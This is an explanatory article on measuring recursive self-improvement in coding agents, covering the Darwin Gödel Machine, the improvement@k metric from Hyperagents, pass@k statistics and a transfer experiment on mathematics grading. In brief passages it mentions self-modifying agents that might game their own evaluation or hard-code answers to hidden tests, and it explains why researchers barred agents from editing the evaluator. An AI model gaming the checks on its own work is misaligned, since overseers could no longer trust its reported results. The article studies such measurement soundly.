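# Measuring recursive self-improvement in coding agents: improvement@k and what it can and cannot show

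## What it means for an agent to get better at improving

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 wrote of an "intelligence explosion" among machines able to design more capable successors. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized it as the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Nobody has a practical way to produce such proofs for real AI systems, and the programs researchers now build don't use them. Many are coding agents that rewrite their own code, run a benchmark and build on the changes that work.

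Scores in these experiments rise, sometimes by a lot, but they measure how well an agent solves tasks. Recursive self-improvement is about how well an agent makes improvements, and an agent could become much better at fixing bugs without getting any better at improving agents.

### Coding agents and their scores

A coding agent is a program that does software work by calling a language model, known as the *base model*. The ordinary code around the model, together with its prompts, tools and memory, is the *harness*, which some papers call a "scaffold". The base model only takes in text and produces more text, so the harness has to carry out the work. It sends the model a prompt, looks in the reply for a command, such as opening a file or running tests, executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the work is finished or time runs out.

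A coding agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its base model. If the harness's only editing tool overwrites whole files, the model has to reprint a thousand-line file to change one line, which is slow and makes mistakes more likely. With a better editing tool, the same model will solve more tasks.

A harness is a folder of source code, so a coding agent can edit it like any other software project. A researcher copies the folder and gives the agent the copy and a task, such as "add a way to view part of a file". The edited copy is a new agent, though in most of these experiments the base model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change.

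To find out whether the new agent is better, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks with automatic grading. The score is the share of tasks solved. *SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 tasks from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, in 12 Python projects; the best model of that year solved 1.96% of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests. After the agent changes the code, the grader runs some tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and others that already passed and should still pass. The agent must pass all of these tests to solve the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024, after engineers had screened out many with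 vague descriptions or unfair tests.

Polyglot is smaller and more self-contained. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, it consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in six programming languages, and unit tests again grade the solutions. The public leaderboard gives a model a second attempt after showing it the test errors.

The SWE-bench tasks are no longer a good measure of the strongest models. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, when the top score was 80.9%. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, along with signs that some of the solutions had been in models' training data. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too, and the company withdrew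 the recommendation. These defects matter less when comparing two harnesses around one base model, since the bad tests and memorised answers are the same for both, but they still limit how high an agent can legitimately score.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known loop of this sort. It replaces Schmidhuber's proof with an experiment, making each change and running the benchmark to see whether it helps. The loop stores its agents in an *archive*, a growing family tree. The archive starts with one plain agent that has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or overwrites entire files.

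A round begins with the choice of a parent. Every agent in the archive with a score below 100% gets a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $a$ is its benchmark score and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The loop then draws a parent at random, with probability proportional to weight. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent at 20% has 0.047, about a tenth as much. Once the 50% agent has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1. Strong agents therefore get most of the turns, but a weak one always has some chance.

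Next comes a diagnosis, and the parent does not make it. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed, the patch it produced and the test results. From these o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up in the style of a GitHub issue. (The prompt even includes the hidden tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no hard-coded answers.)

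The parent then implements this issue in its own code to produce the child. Two changes in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent were sensible ones that a competent engineer might make in an afternoon. One made the harness check each patch before submission and, if the patch was empty or touched only test files, reset the repository and try again, up to three attempts in total. The other added an option to view a range of lines instead of a whole file.

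The loop now tests the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then on 50 more. On SWE-bench, the loop tests the child on another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive. The results are *development scores*, meaning scores that the loop itself uses to determine what happens next.

In the last step, the loop adds a child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children met that condition, and the loop discarded the rest. It keeps low-scoring agents because a change that lowers the score may make later improvements possible. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two children scored below their parents.

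Zhang and colleagues ran 80 such rounds on each benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0% with the same base model throughout, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best verified open-source agent of the time, which was hand-designed, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The paper also includes a second pair of Polyglot figures, 14.0% and 38.0%, from the 50 tasks that the loop used to compare agents. When a loop picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner has usually had some luck on those particular tasks, so its score tends to drop on a wider set. The full benchmark is the fairer measure, although it still contains the 50 tasks.

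### A second early case

At about the same time, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran a simpler loop in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The best agent so far always makes the next modification. It reviews the archive of earlier agents and their results, chooses an improvement itself and implements it. The ranking of agents gives half the weight to benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and running time. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

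The score rose and fell between those two numbers. The agent scored 38% after round 4, 27% after round 8, 47% after round 9, 27% again after round 13, 53% after round 14 and 51% at the end. The headline figure is thus the highest score in a single run, on tasks that were also used to help choose the agents. Each task had a five-minute limit, which Robeyns and colleagues think may have held down the first scores. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, so some of the 36 points may reflect the agent finishing within the limit more often.

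### Why a good coder might be a good improver

Neither loop directly tests whether the final agent is a better improver than the first. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues say they assume it is. They reason that an agent modifies itself by editing code and the benchmark measures skill at editing code, so a higher score should mean more skill at self-modification.

An agent with a precise editing tool will presumably make fewer mistakes in its own source files too, and one statistic from the SWE-bench experiment suggests this. In a control run, where the original agent made every modification, only 32.5% of the children could still edit code, against 51.3% in the full DGM. But the agents in the two runs were modifying different code, so the difference may come partly from the parent agents' code as well as from the skill of the agents editing it.

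A coding benchmark score is limited evidence that an agent can improve itself, because improvement takes more than editing code. Somebody also has to work out why the agent fails and what change would help, and SWE-bench gives little practice at that because every task comes with the problem already written down. In DGM, o1 does this work, using a prompt that the agent cannot alter. Robeyns and colleagues, whose agent had to find its own ideas, report that getting it to produce novel and feasible ones was a key difficulty, and that a poor early idea often made later ideas worse. The score is even weaker evidence in DGM's Polyglot run, where the agents solved benchmark tasks with o3-mini but modified themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That score measures the harness in combination with a model that did none of the improving.

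The assumption has even less support outside coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to DGM, gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which has not necessarily learned anything about rewriting its own code. The paper therefore distinguishes the *task agent*, which solves the tasks, from the *meta agent*, which proposes changes to agents. A plainer name for the meta agent is the *improver*. In DGM one program fills both roles, but its benchmark score measures only how well it solves tasks.

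### Five claims that a rising score might support

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate five claims that authors base on such experiments. One is about the product, the final agent, and the other four are about the process that produced it. To see how much these claims differ, suppose that an agent scores 30% on a benchmark, spends 20 rounds rewriting its own harness, and then scores 45%.

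The *product* claim is that the final agent is better than the initial one when both have the same budget for solving tasks. The rise from 30% to 45% is direct evidence for this claim. The evidence is strongest if the numbers are *audit scores*, which come from *held-out tasks* (tasks that nobody used to choose changes) and a grader that also played no part in choosing them. If 45% is a development score, some of the 15 points may be luck of the kind that inflated DGM's Polyglot result. A company that only wants a good coding agent needs to test only the product claim.

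*Accumulation* means that audited performance rises over the successive rounds that the loop retains. Starting and final scores alone cannot show this. The invented agent may have gained all 15 points in round 2, when it acquired a decent file editor, and made no net gain over the remaining 18 rounds. To establish accumulation, one has to audit the agents in between.

A single run also provides little evidence of *repeatability*, meaning that the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start. Nine other runs might have ended near 32%. Running the final agent on the benchmark ten times would measure how much that agent's score varies, but not how much the outcome of the search varies. DGM provides some evidence of repeatability, with three runs on Polyglot that reached a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These are presumably development scores, because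 the mean is much closer to the 38.0% from the 50-task subset than to the 30.7% on the full benchmark.

All of this could be true of a loop whose improver never changes, as Chen and colleagues point out. An unchanging improver can keep finding useful edits, round after round and run after run. In DGM's control run, which is close to a real example, the original agent made every modification and the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39.0%.

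*Improver gain*, the claim that sets recursive self-improvement apart, is that a later improver produces better agents than an earlier one from the same start and with the same budget. For the invented agent, the original improver would get ten attempts to improve the 30% version, and its best result might score 36%. The improver from round 20 would then get the same 30% version and ten attempts. If its best result also scores 36%, the improver gain is zero, and the climb to 45% came from continued attempts. If it reaches 41%, the improver gain is 5 points. This kind of experiment is called a *same-start comparison*, or swap test.

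The original run cannot replace that experiment, because its early improver worked on a weak agent and its late improver on a strong one. Progress may slow near 45% even if the improver has become better, because the remaining tasks are too hard for the base model. It may also speed up with an unchanged improver if the current version of the agent has a flaw that is easy to fix. An agent's ability to edit its improver also doesn't guarantee that its edits will be good.

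*Compounding* means that the improver gains themselves grow over successive rounds. Suppose same-start comparisons are run at rounds 5, 10, 15 and 20, each against the improver from five rounds earlier. Gains of 1, 2, 4 and 7 points would show compounding over those rounds, while gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0 would mean that the improver got better, but by less each time. Compounding is the claim closest to Good's intelligence explosion, and it needs the most evidence, since a single same-start comparison yields only one number in the series. Robeyns and colleagues gave compounding as a reason for building a self-improving agent, but qualified it with the word "hopefully".

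## How to compute improvement@k

A same-start comparison needs a score for how good an agent each improver produced in its allotted attempts. *Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, first released in March 2026) defines one called *improvement@k*, or imp@k. It measures how much better the best task agent performs than the starting task agent when a fixed improver has k attempts.

### Definition and procedure

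The metric has four inputs besides k. M is the improver, A is the task agent it starts from, and T is the set of evaluation tasks. G is the agent-generation algorithm, meaning the loop around the improver, which determines what agent the improver edits next and what information it gets. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{imp}@k(M,A,G,T)=\max_{A'\in\mathcal{A}^{(k)}}\mathrm{Evaluate}(A',T)-\mathrm{Evaluate}(A,T)$$

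where $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of task agents that M generates within k steps and Evaluate gives an agent's score on T. If the starting agent scores 0.28 and the best of ten new agents scores 0.36, imp@10 is 0.08. M may edit A or any agent descended from A, so the tenth agent could be a distant descendant.

The main text of the paper words the definition a little differently, and the published values follow that wording. The procedure is then:

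1. Write down M, A, G and k. M includes the improver's base model as well as its code and prompts.
2. Split the tasks into training, validation and test sets. Zhang and colleagues measured imp@k on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with 100 tasks in each set.
3. Score A on all three sets and start an archive that contains only A.
4. Let G draw a parent from the archive.
5. Give M the parent's code, the archive and the results on the training tasks, and let it edit the code. Use the original copy of M every time.
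6. If the child runs, score it on the training and validation tasks and add it to the archive. If it doesn't run, the attempt still counts.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until M has had k attempts.
8. Take the child with the highest validation score, run it on the test tasks and subtract A's test score.
9. Repeat the whole run from step 3. Zhang and colleagues did five runs per condition and reported the median.

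Two details of step 6 can change the result. The first is the check that decides whether a child gets a full evaluation. As in DGM, each child starts with ten training tasks. To go on to the rest, it must get at least one right in math grading, or more than 40% on Polyglot. A child that fails gets zero on every task it did not attempt, so a stricter check could eliminate an agent that would have won. The second detail is what k counts. The pseudocode allows several parents in one iteration, and the archive leaves out children that don't run, so 50 iterations, 50 attempts and 50 working children can be three different budgets.

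Step 5 always uses the original improver because the result should measure only that improver. In an ordinary Hyperagents run, each child has its own edited copy of the improver and uses it when it becomes a parent. After 50 rounds, the best agent would be the work of many improvers, and a later one might be responsible for the gain. When M is fixed, a child's code may still contain changes to the improver, but the loop never runs them.

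M's code stays fixed during the run, but M gains information with each attempt. On its twentieth attempt, it can read the results of the previous nineteen. If M also writes notes to a file, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep that file between attempts. Keeping it measures an improver that can carry lessons forward, while deleting it measures one that has to work them out again from the archive. Either choice is reasonable if it is the same for every improver in the comparison.

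### Why pass@k statistics do not carry over

The name improvement@k resembles pass@k, an older metric for models that write code. For pass@k, a model writes k programs for the same problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes the unit tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One version solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one program each and 77.5% with 100 programs each.

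Generating exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With five programs, two of them correct, and k = 2, the fraction is 3/10, so pass@2 is 0.7. The same batch of samples can be used to compute pass@k for every k up to n.

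*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes the samples are independent draws from the model. An improver's attempts usually depend on earlier ones. For example, the third child may descend from the first, and M may have used information about why the second one failed. Picking ten children at random from a run of 50 is therefore not equivalent to a run of ten, since the best of them may have scored well because of an ancestor that is not among the ten. A second estimate of imp@10 requires a second run, so measuring the metric well takes a lot of compute.

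The one exception is when G always gives M the original agent A and hides all earlier results, which makes the children independent. Then imp@k, as the formula defines it, is an ordinary best-of-k score minus a constant. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes best-of-k as the counterpart of pass@k for continuous scores, and gives an unbiased estimator that reuses one batch of samples in the same way. Using this estimator would take less compute, but it would measure an improver that cannot build on its own work, and building on earlier work is most of what these loops do.

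### The text and the formula disagree

In the main text of *Hyperagents*, the best agent is the one with the highest validation score, and imp@k is its gain on the test tasks. The formula in the appendix has no validation set. It takes the highest score on T, so if T is the test set, the best agent is selected by its test score.

In an invented example of how much the two can differ, the starting agent scores 0.28 on the test tasks and M has five attempts.

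| k | Validation score of new child | Test score of new child | Child selected on validation | imp@k, text | imp@k, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The rule in the text gives an imp@5 of 0.03. The fourth child has the best validation score but a lower test score than the second child, so the result drops from 0.05 to 0.03 when the fourth replaces the second. The third child has the best test score, but the rule never selects it. The formula includes it from k = 3 onward and gives 0.11. Because the formula takes a maximum, its value cannot fall as more agents are added within a run.

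Pass@k has the same gap between what a model generates and what a user can pick out. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle who knows the unit tests choose among the k programs. When they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability under the model, the share of problems solved fell from 77.5% to 44.5%. AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions are a closer case. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

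The text's rule is better for a headline figure, because people deploying an agent cannot choose it by its score on tasks that have not come up yet. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the metric this way. The objective in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly scores the system that the procedure finally releases rather than the best candidate it generated. The formula's value is still worth reporting as a second number. In the example, better selection could have recovered at most the difference of 0.08, and some of that is probably luck, as with DGM's best Polyglot score.

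The two rules also differ in how often they use the test set. For k = 5, the text's rule needs test scores for two agents, the starting agent and child 4, while the formula needs them for all six. Filling in the whole column of the table takes scores for four agents, because children 1 and 2 each led for a time.

The text's rule depends on a good validation set, which Zhang and colleagues don't have for coding. They split Polyglot into 60 training tasks and 165 test tasks and select on training scores, although M has studied the results on the training tasks. Anyone measuring imp@k on Polyglot should probably set aside some of the 60 for validation. Math grading does have a validation set, but G uses its scores to choose parents during the run, and the final selection uses them again. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use separate data for these two steps. Their agents train on 80% of the labelled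 data, another 10% guides the search, and the last 10% is used only to pick the final entry. With this setup, they found that earlier agents had got worse over long searches because of noisy evaluation, not memorised data.

### Choices to make before the run

A small k favours an improver whose first ideas are good, and a large k favours one that keeps finding improvements after the obvious fixes. Suppose improver A has gained 0.06 after 5 attempts and 0.08 after 50, while improver B has gained 0.01 after 5 and 0.15 after 50. A scores higher at k = 5 and B at k = 50. It is therefore important to fix k in advance. In the table above, someone who chose k afterwards could pick k = 3 and report 0.05.

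In practice the budget will often decide. Zhang and colleagues used k = 50. They estimate that 100 iterations of self-modification take about 33 million tokens, so 50 would take about 16.5 million. Scoring a child on the 60 Polyglot training tasks takes another 0.89 million, or up to 44.5 million for 50 children, which means that evaluation costs more than the improving does. In math grading, 100 tasks take only 0.11 million tokens per child. (Attempts are a poor unit of cost in any case, because one improver may spend far more on each attempt than another.)

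Reporting a curve over k avoids relying on a single value. Ren and colleagues argue that evaluations of self-improving agents should track performance over successive iterations under a cumulative budget, and a curve of imp@1, imp@2 and so on does this for an improver. The curve takes little extra work because a run of 50 attempts already contains a run of ten. However, the first ten attempts are not exactly equivalent to a separate run of ten if M is given the run's length. The improver in *Hyperagents* receives the number of remaining iterations, and it may try riskier changes with 40 left than with none.

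The starting agent matters at least as much as k. In the math-grading experiment, the initial task agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Fixing the format can raise the score a lot, and without that fix the score stays near zero whatever else the improver does well. Starting from such an agent tests whether the improver can diagnose a single fault more than it tests general skill at improving agents. If the starting agent is already highly tuned, even a very good improver may find little left to fix. The most informative starting point is an agent that works but has obvious room for improvement, and using several such agents is better than using one.

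The generation algorithm can perform some of the steps that would otherwise fall to the improver. Zhang and colleagues measured imp@k under two such algorithms. In one, M carries out instructions from DGM's fixed diagnosis step. In the other, M has to decide what to change, so the result also depends on its diagnosis. The formula for weighting parents can also affect which agents the same improver works on. *Hyperagents* compares each agent's score with the average of the three best in the archive, whereas the original DGM used a fixed 0.5. With the validation scores in the table, and assuming neither agent has children yet, child 4 would be about 2.6 times as likely as child 5 to become the next parent under the *Hyperagents* formula, and 3.5 times as likely under the original one.

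The evaluator must also decide whether the starting agent, A, can be selected. Both versions of the definition include only generated agents, so imp@k can be negative. If M had produced only the fifth child in the table, the result would be −0.01. A company would presumably keep its old agent if nothing new did better on the validation tasks, and including A in the selection imitates this. If A had a validation score of 0.46, it would be selected over all five children and imp@5 would be 0. For measuring improvers, leaving A out is more informative, because including it would give a score of zero both to an improver that does nothing and to one that breaks every agent it modifies.

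Finally, imp@k uses the score of only one child. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that a coding agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Its alternative metric, CMP, aggregates the scores of all an agent's descendants. The five children in the table average 0.32 on the test tasks, 0.04 above the starting score. An average like this shows whether an improver's changes usually help, whereas a single lucky child can produce a high imp@k. But the average also penalises an improver for bold attempts that fail, even though the user can discard them.

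### A point is not always worth the same

Zhang and colleagues admit that imp@k weights gains of the same size equally, regardless of the starting score. A rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts the same as one from 0.7 to 0.8, although the second may be much harder. The first closes a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, while the second closes a third.

One alternative is to report the share of the gap to a perfect score that was closed, which is $(s_1-s_0)/(1-s_0)$ when the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an environment where AI agents improve another model and its harness, averages this share over five benchmarks to get its RSI-Index. The best agent raised SWE-bench Verified from 17.67% to 50.33%, which closes 40% of the gap, and the mathematics benchmark AIME from 31.67% to 97.78%, which closes 97%. The AIME gain is about twice as large in percentage points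 and 2.4 times as large as a share of the gap.

Another alternative is the change in log-odds. The log-odds of a score $s$ are $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks.

| Change in score | Absolute gain | Share of gap closed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
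| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Neither alternative is clearly better than the plain gain. The share of the gap is measured against a perfect score, which may not be possible. If a tenth of the tasks are broken, the highest possible score is 0.9, and going from 0.7 to 0.8 closes half of the reachable gap, not a third. The share also gives more weight to losses from a high starting score. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as −1.0 and a fall from 0.1 to 0.0 as −0.11, so one bad result on an easy benchmark can dominate an average.

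Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9. This seems wrong when the first few points come from fixing an output format. Log-odds are also undefined at a score of zero, which is where the math-grading experiment began. The usual fix is to add half a task to both the solved and the unsolved count, but the measured improvement then depends on the size of the benchmark. A rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts as 3.1 on a benchmark of 100 tasks and 5.4 on one of 1,000.

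Zhang and colleagues reply that the problem does not affect their own analyses, which compare methods under matched starting conditions and budgets. This is right for rankings, because when two improvers start from the same score, all three measures rise with the final score and so agree on which run was better. The reply doesn't cover comparisons between different starting scores, or claims of compounding, which depend on the size of the differences as well as their order. Suppose four successive improvers, each working from the same start, produce agents that score 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The gains from one improver to the next shrink in absolute terms (0.20, 0.15 and 0.10) but grow in log-odds (0.85, 0.89 and 1.21). A claim of compounding that holds on only one scale is weak, and a paper should at least report the raw starting and final scores so that readers can try the others.

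### What one value describes

An imp@k value describes one improver, with its base model, under one generation algorithm, from one starting agent and on one set of tasks. It can depend heavily on the tasks. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes a system whose improver changes over time, and reports a test in which several versions of the improver each modified the same starting agent. That agent scored 48.25 on coding and 34.52 on question answering. After modification by version 1 of the improver, it scored 46.32 and 45.04, and after modification by version 2, 67.90 and 43.99. On coding, version 1 lowered the score by about 2 points and version 2 raised it by almost 20. On question answering, version 1 came out about a point ahead, which may well be noise, so a researcher who tested only question answering would have had no reason to prefer version 2.

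The gain also depends on the starting agent. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues write it as $g(s, I)$, where $s$ is the state of the system and $I$ is the improver that works on it. An imp@k value is a single value of this function, so even a very high value for the latest improver is not evidence of improver gain until someone has run the earlier improver from the same $s$.

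## The Hyperagents experiment that introduced the metric

Zhang and colleagues devised imp@k to test whether the improvers in their system learn something general about improving agents, or only tricks for the tasks they evolved on. Improvers that had evolved on reviewing papers and training robots reached an imp@50 of 0.63 on a third kind of task, grading mathematics, while the improver that every run started with reached 0.0. The difference is probably real, but much of its size comes from the experiment's unusual starting point.

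### An improver that can rewrite itself

The Hyperagents system keeps DGM's archive but drops the fixed step in which a separate model diagnoses each failure. Each agent in the archive is a *hyperagent*, a single Python program that contains both a task agent and an improver. The improver can edit the whole program, including its own code.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends the task to the base model in a single call, with a generic prompt that doesn't explain what a valid answer looks like. Its improver has a tool for running shell commands, a tool for viewing and editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

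Nearly everything in the program can be changed, including the prompts, the tools, the memory, the code that reads the model's answers, and the number and order of calls to the base model. Zhang and colleagues do not let the agent change the evaluator, the task data, the base model, the number of iterations or the rule for choosing parents. They restrict these for safety, to keep runs comparable and to prevent an agent from gaming its own evaluation.

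One side experiment relaxes the restriction on choosing parents. The system starts by picking parents at random, and the agents may rewrite the selection code. The average test score across paper review and robotics reached 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the usual hand-designed rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. The imp@k results all use the hand-designed rule, which keeps the generation algorithm the same for every improver, as a comparison requires.

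### The transfer test

The improvers came from five runs of 100 iterations each, in which the system worked on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the task agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The training task is to walk forward, and the test task is to raise the torso as high as possible, which requires jumping and therefore a different reward function. Test scores on paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing AI reviewer. Test scores on reward design rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for the obvious reward function.

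To test the improvers rather than the agents they produced, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each run, chosen by how much its descendants had improved on it, and moved it to mathematics grading. Each grading task consists of an olympiad problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines. The agent must give the candidate solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading and Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the code.

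Zhang and colleagues transferred both parts of each hyperagent to the new domain. The task agent became the starting agent, and the improver had 50 iterations to improve it without changing itself. For comparison, they ran the initial hyperagent in the same way. They also transferred agents from a customised DGM, whose diagnosis prompt they had rewritten by hand to suit paper review and reward design.

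| Origin of improver and task agent | What decides the next change | Starting score | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial program | DGM's fixed diagnosis step | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Initial program | The improver | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Customised DGM runs | DGM's fixed diagnosis step | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |
| Hyperagents runs | The improver | 0.0 | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

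(The last interval stops at the median because three of the five runs ended at exactly 0.63 and none ended higher.)

The 0.0 for the customised DGM agents is weak evidence against them. In their algorithm, a fixed step determines what to change, and Zhang and colleagues describe DGM's version of that step as tailored to coding. A good improver that gets unsuitable instructions may produce nothing useful. The better comparison is between the initial program and the transferred hyperagents when both choose their own changes. The difference there is 0.63, which the paper reports as significant (p < 0.05).

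### Separating the improver from the task agent

That comparison still changes both the improver and the task agent, since the transferred improver worked on the transferred task agent and the initial improver worked on the initial one. In their audit, Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the experiment as a same-start comparison.

Both task agents scored 0.0 at the start, but agents with equal scores can still differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both score zero, where any improver raises the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If a researcher tests the earlier improver on the first agent and the later improver on the second, the later one appears 0.7 better, although the two improvers are equally good.

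A transferred task agent could well be easy to improve. The best paper-review agent, for example, had gained error handling, more careful extraction of the model's answer and an instruction to reply with exactly one of two words. A small edit may be enough to make an agent like that give usable grades.

The version of *Hyperagents* current on 17 October 2026 contains an ablation that separates the effects of the task agent and the improver. Zhang and colleagues listed the code edits that led from the initial program to each transferred hyperagent, then removed all the edits to one of the two parts. This gave them an evolved task agent with the initial improver, and an initial task agent with the evolved improver. They ran each combination for the same 50 iterations on mathematics grading, again with an improver that could not change.

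| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The table contains two comparisons of improvers that start from the same task agents. When they start from the initial task agent, the initial improver has a median of 0.00 and the transferred improvers have a median of 0.62, an improver gain of 0.62. When they start from the transferred task agents, the medians are 0.10 and 0.63, a gain of 0.53. Transferred task agents add almost nothing when the improver is also transferred, and the last two rows have the same mean, 0.606.

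The ablation answers the objection in the audit. The objection was reasonable, though, because in one run the initial improver reached 0.56 when given an evolved task agent to work on. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only that hyperagent, they could not have told whether its improver or its task agent was responsible for the result.

Anyone repeating the procedure can sort edits by file only if the improver and the task agent are in separate files. An evolved program may also contain tools or notes that both of them use, and the evaluator has to decide in advance whether those belong to the improver or the task agent. The budgets match only in the number of iterations, because an evolved improver may make more calls to the base model in each one.

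### What a start at zero can measure

The starting agents scored 0.0 because of the format of their answers, not because o4-mini could not grade olympiad solutions. Zhang and colleagues describe one run, started from a transferred hyperagent, in which the task agent also tended to solve the problem instead of grading the solution. An agent in generation 3 corrected this with a prompt that listed and defined the grades.

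A fault like this makes the score close to all-or-nothing. Of the 20 runs in the ablation, nine ended at 0.19 or below and eleven ended at 0.54 or above. There are four possible grades and 100 test tasks, so the most common grade must be right for at least 25 tasks, and a program that always gave that grade would score at least 0.25 without reading any mathematics. (One evolved grader's prompt puts the two most common grades at about 35% each.) The nine low results are all below 0.25, so most answers in those runs were presumably still unusable, while the other eleven runs ended with a working grader.

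If this is right, imp@50 mainly measured whether the improver found and fixed the fault. The initial improver did so in one of ten runs, counting both task agents, and the transferred improvers did so in all ten. That is good evidence that the transferred improvers were better. But 0.62 is a poor measure of how much better, because it is roughly what o4-mini scores once a program prompts it correctly for a grade and can parse the reply. With a stronger model doing the grading, the gap between the improvers' scores would probably have been larger.

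The score of ProofAutoGrader, the benchmark's hand-made grader, supports this reading. The grader consists of one long prompt, one call to the model and a little code that extracts the grade, and it scores 0.670 on the test tasks. With 50 attempts each, the transferred improvers ended slightly below this score, which people had achieved by writing a good prompt.

The search also gets very little guidance until some agent produces a usable grade. While every agent in the archive scores 0.0, the formula for choosing parents can only favour those with fewer children. A child that is one line away from working scores the same as a hopeless one. An improver can still make progress at this stage by reading the logs, but the initial improver was badly equipped to do so.

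#### A weak baseline

The initial improver's prompt contains the location of the code and an instruction to modify it, but no goal and no suggestion to look at earlier results. Zhang and colleagues call this blind modification and describe how later improvers replaced it. One wrote a function that collects recent evaluation results, computes the success rate, lists the errors and adds this summary to the improver's prompt. Others kept a history of scores, or a file of notes on which changes had worked and why.

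The system made these sensible additions without being told to. In one case, an improver detected that the review agent was accepting 99% of papers, which gave it an accuracy of 49%. After a correction, the accuracy rose to 63%. An improver that checks for this kind of problem should do well on a new grading task where every answer is wrong.

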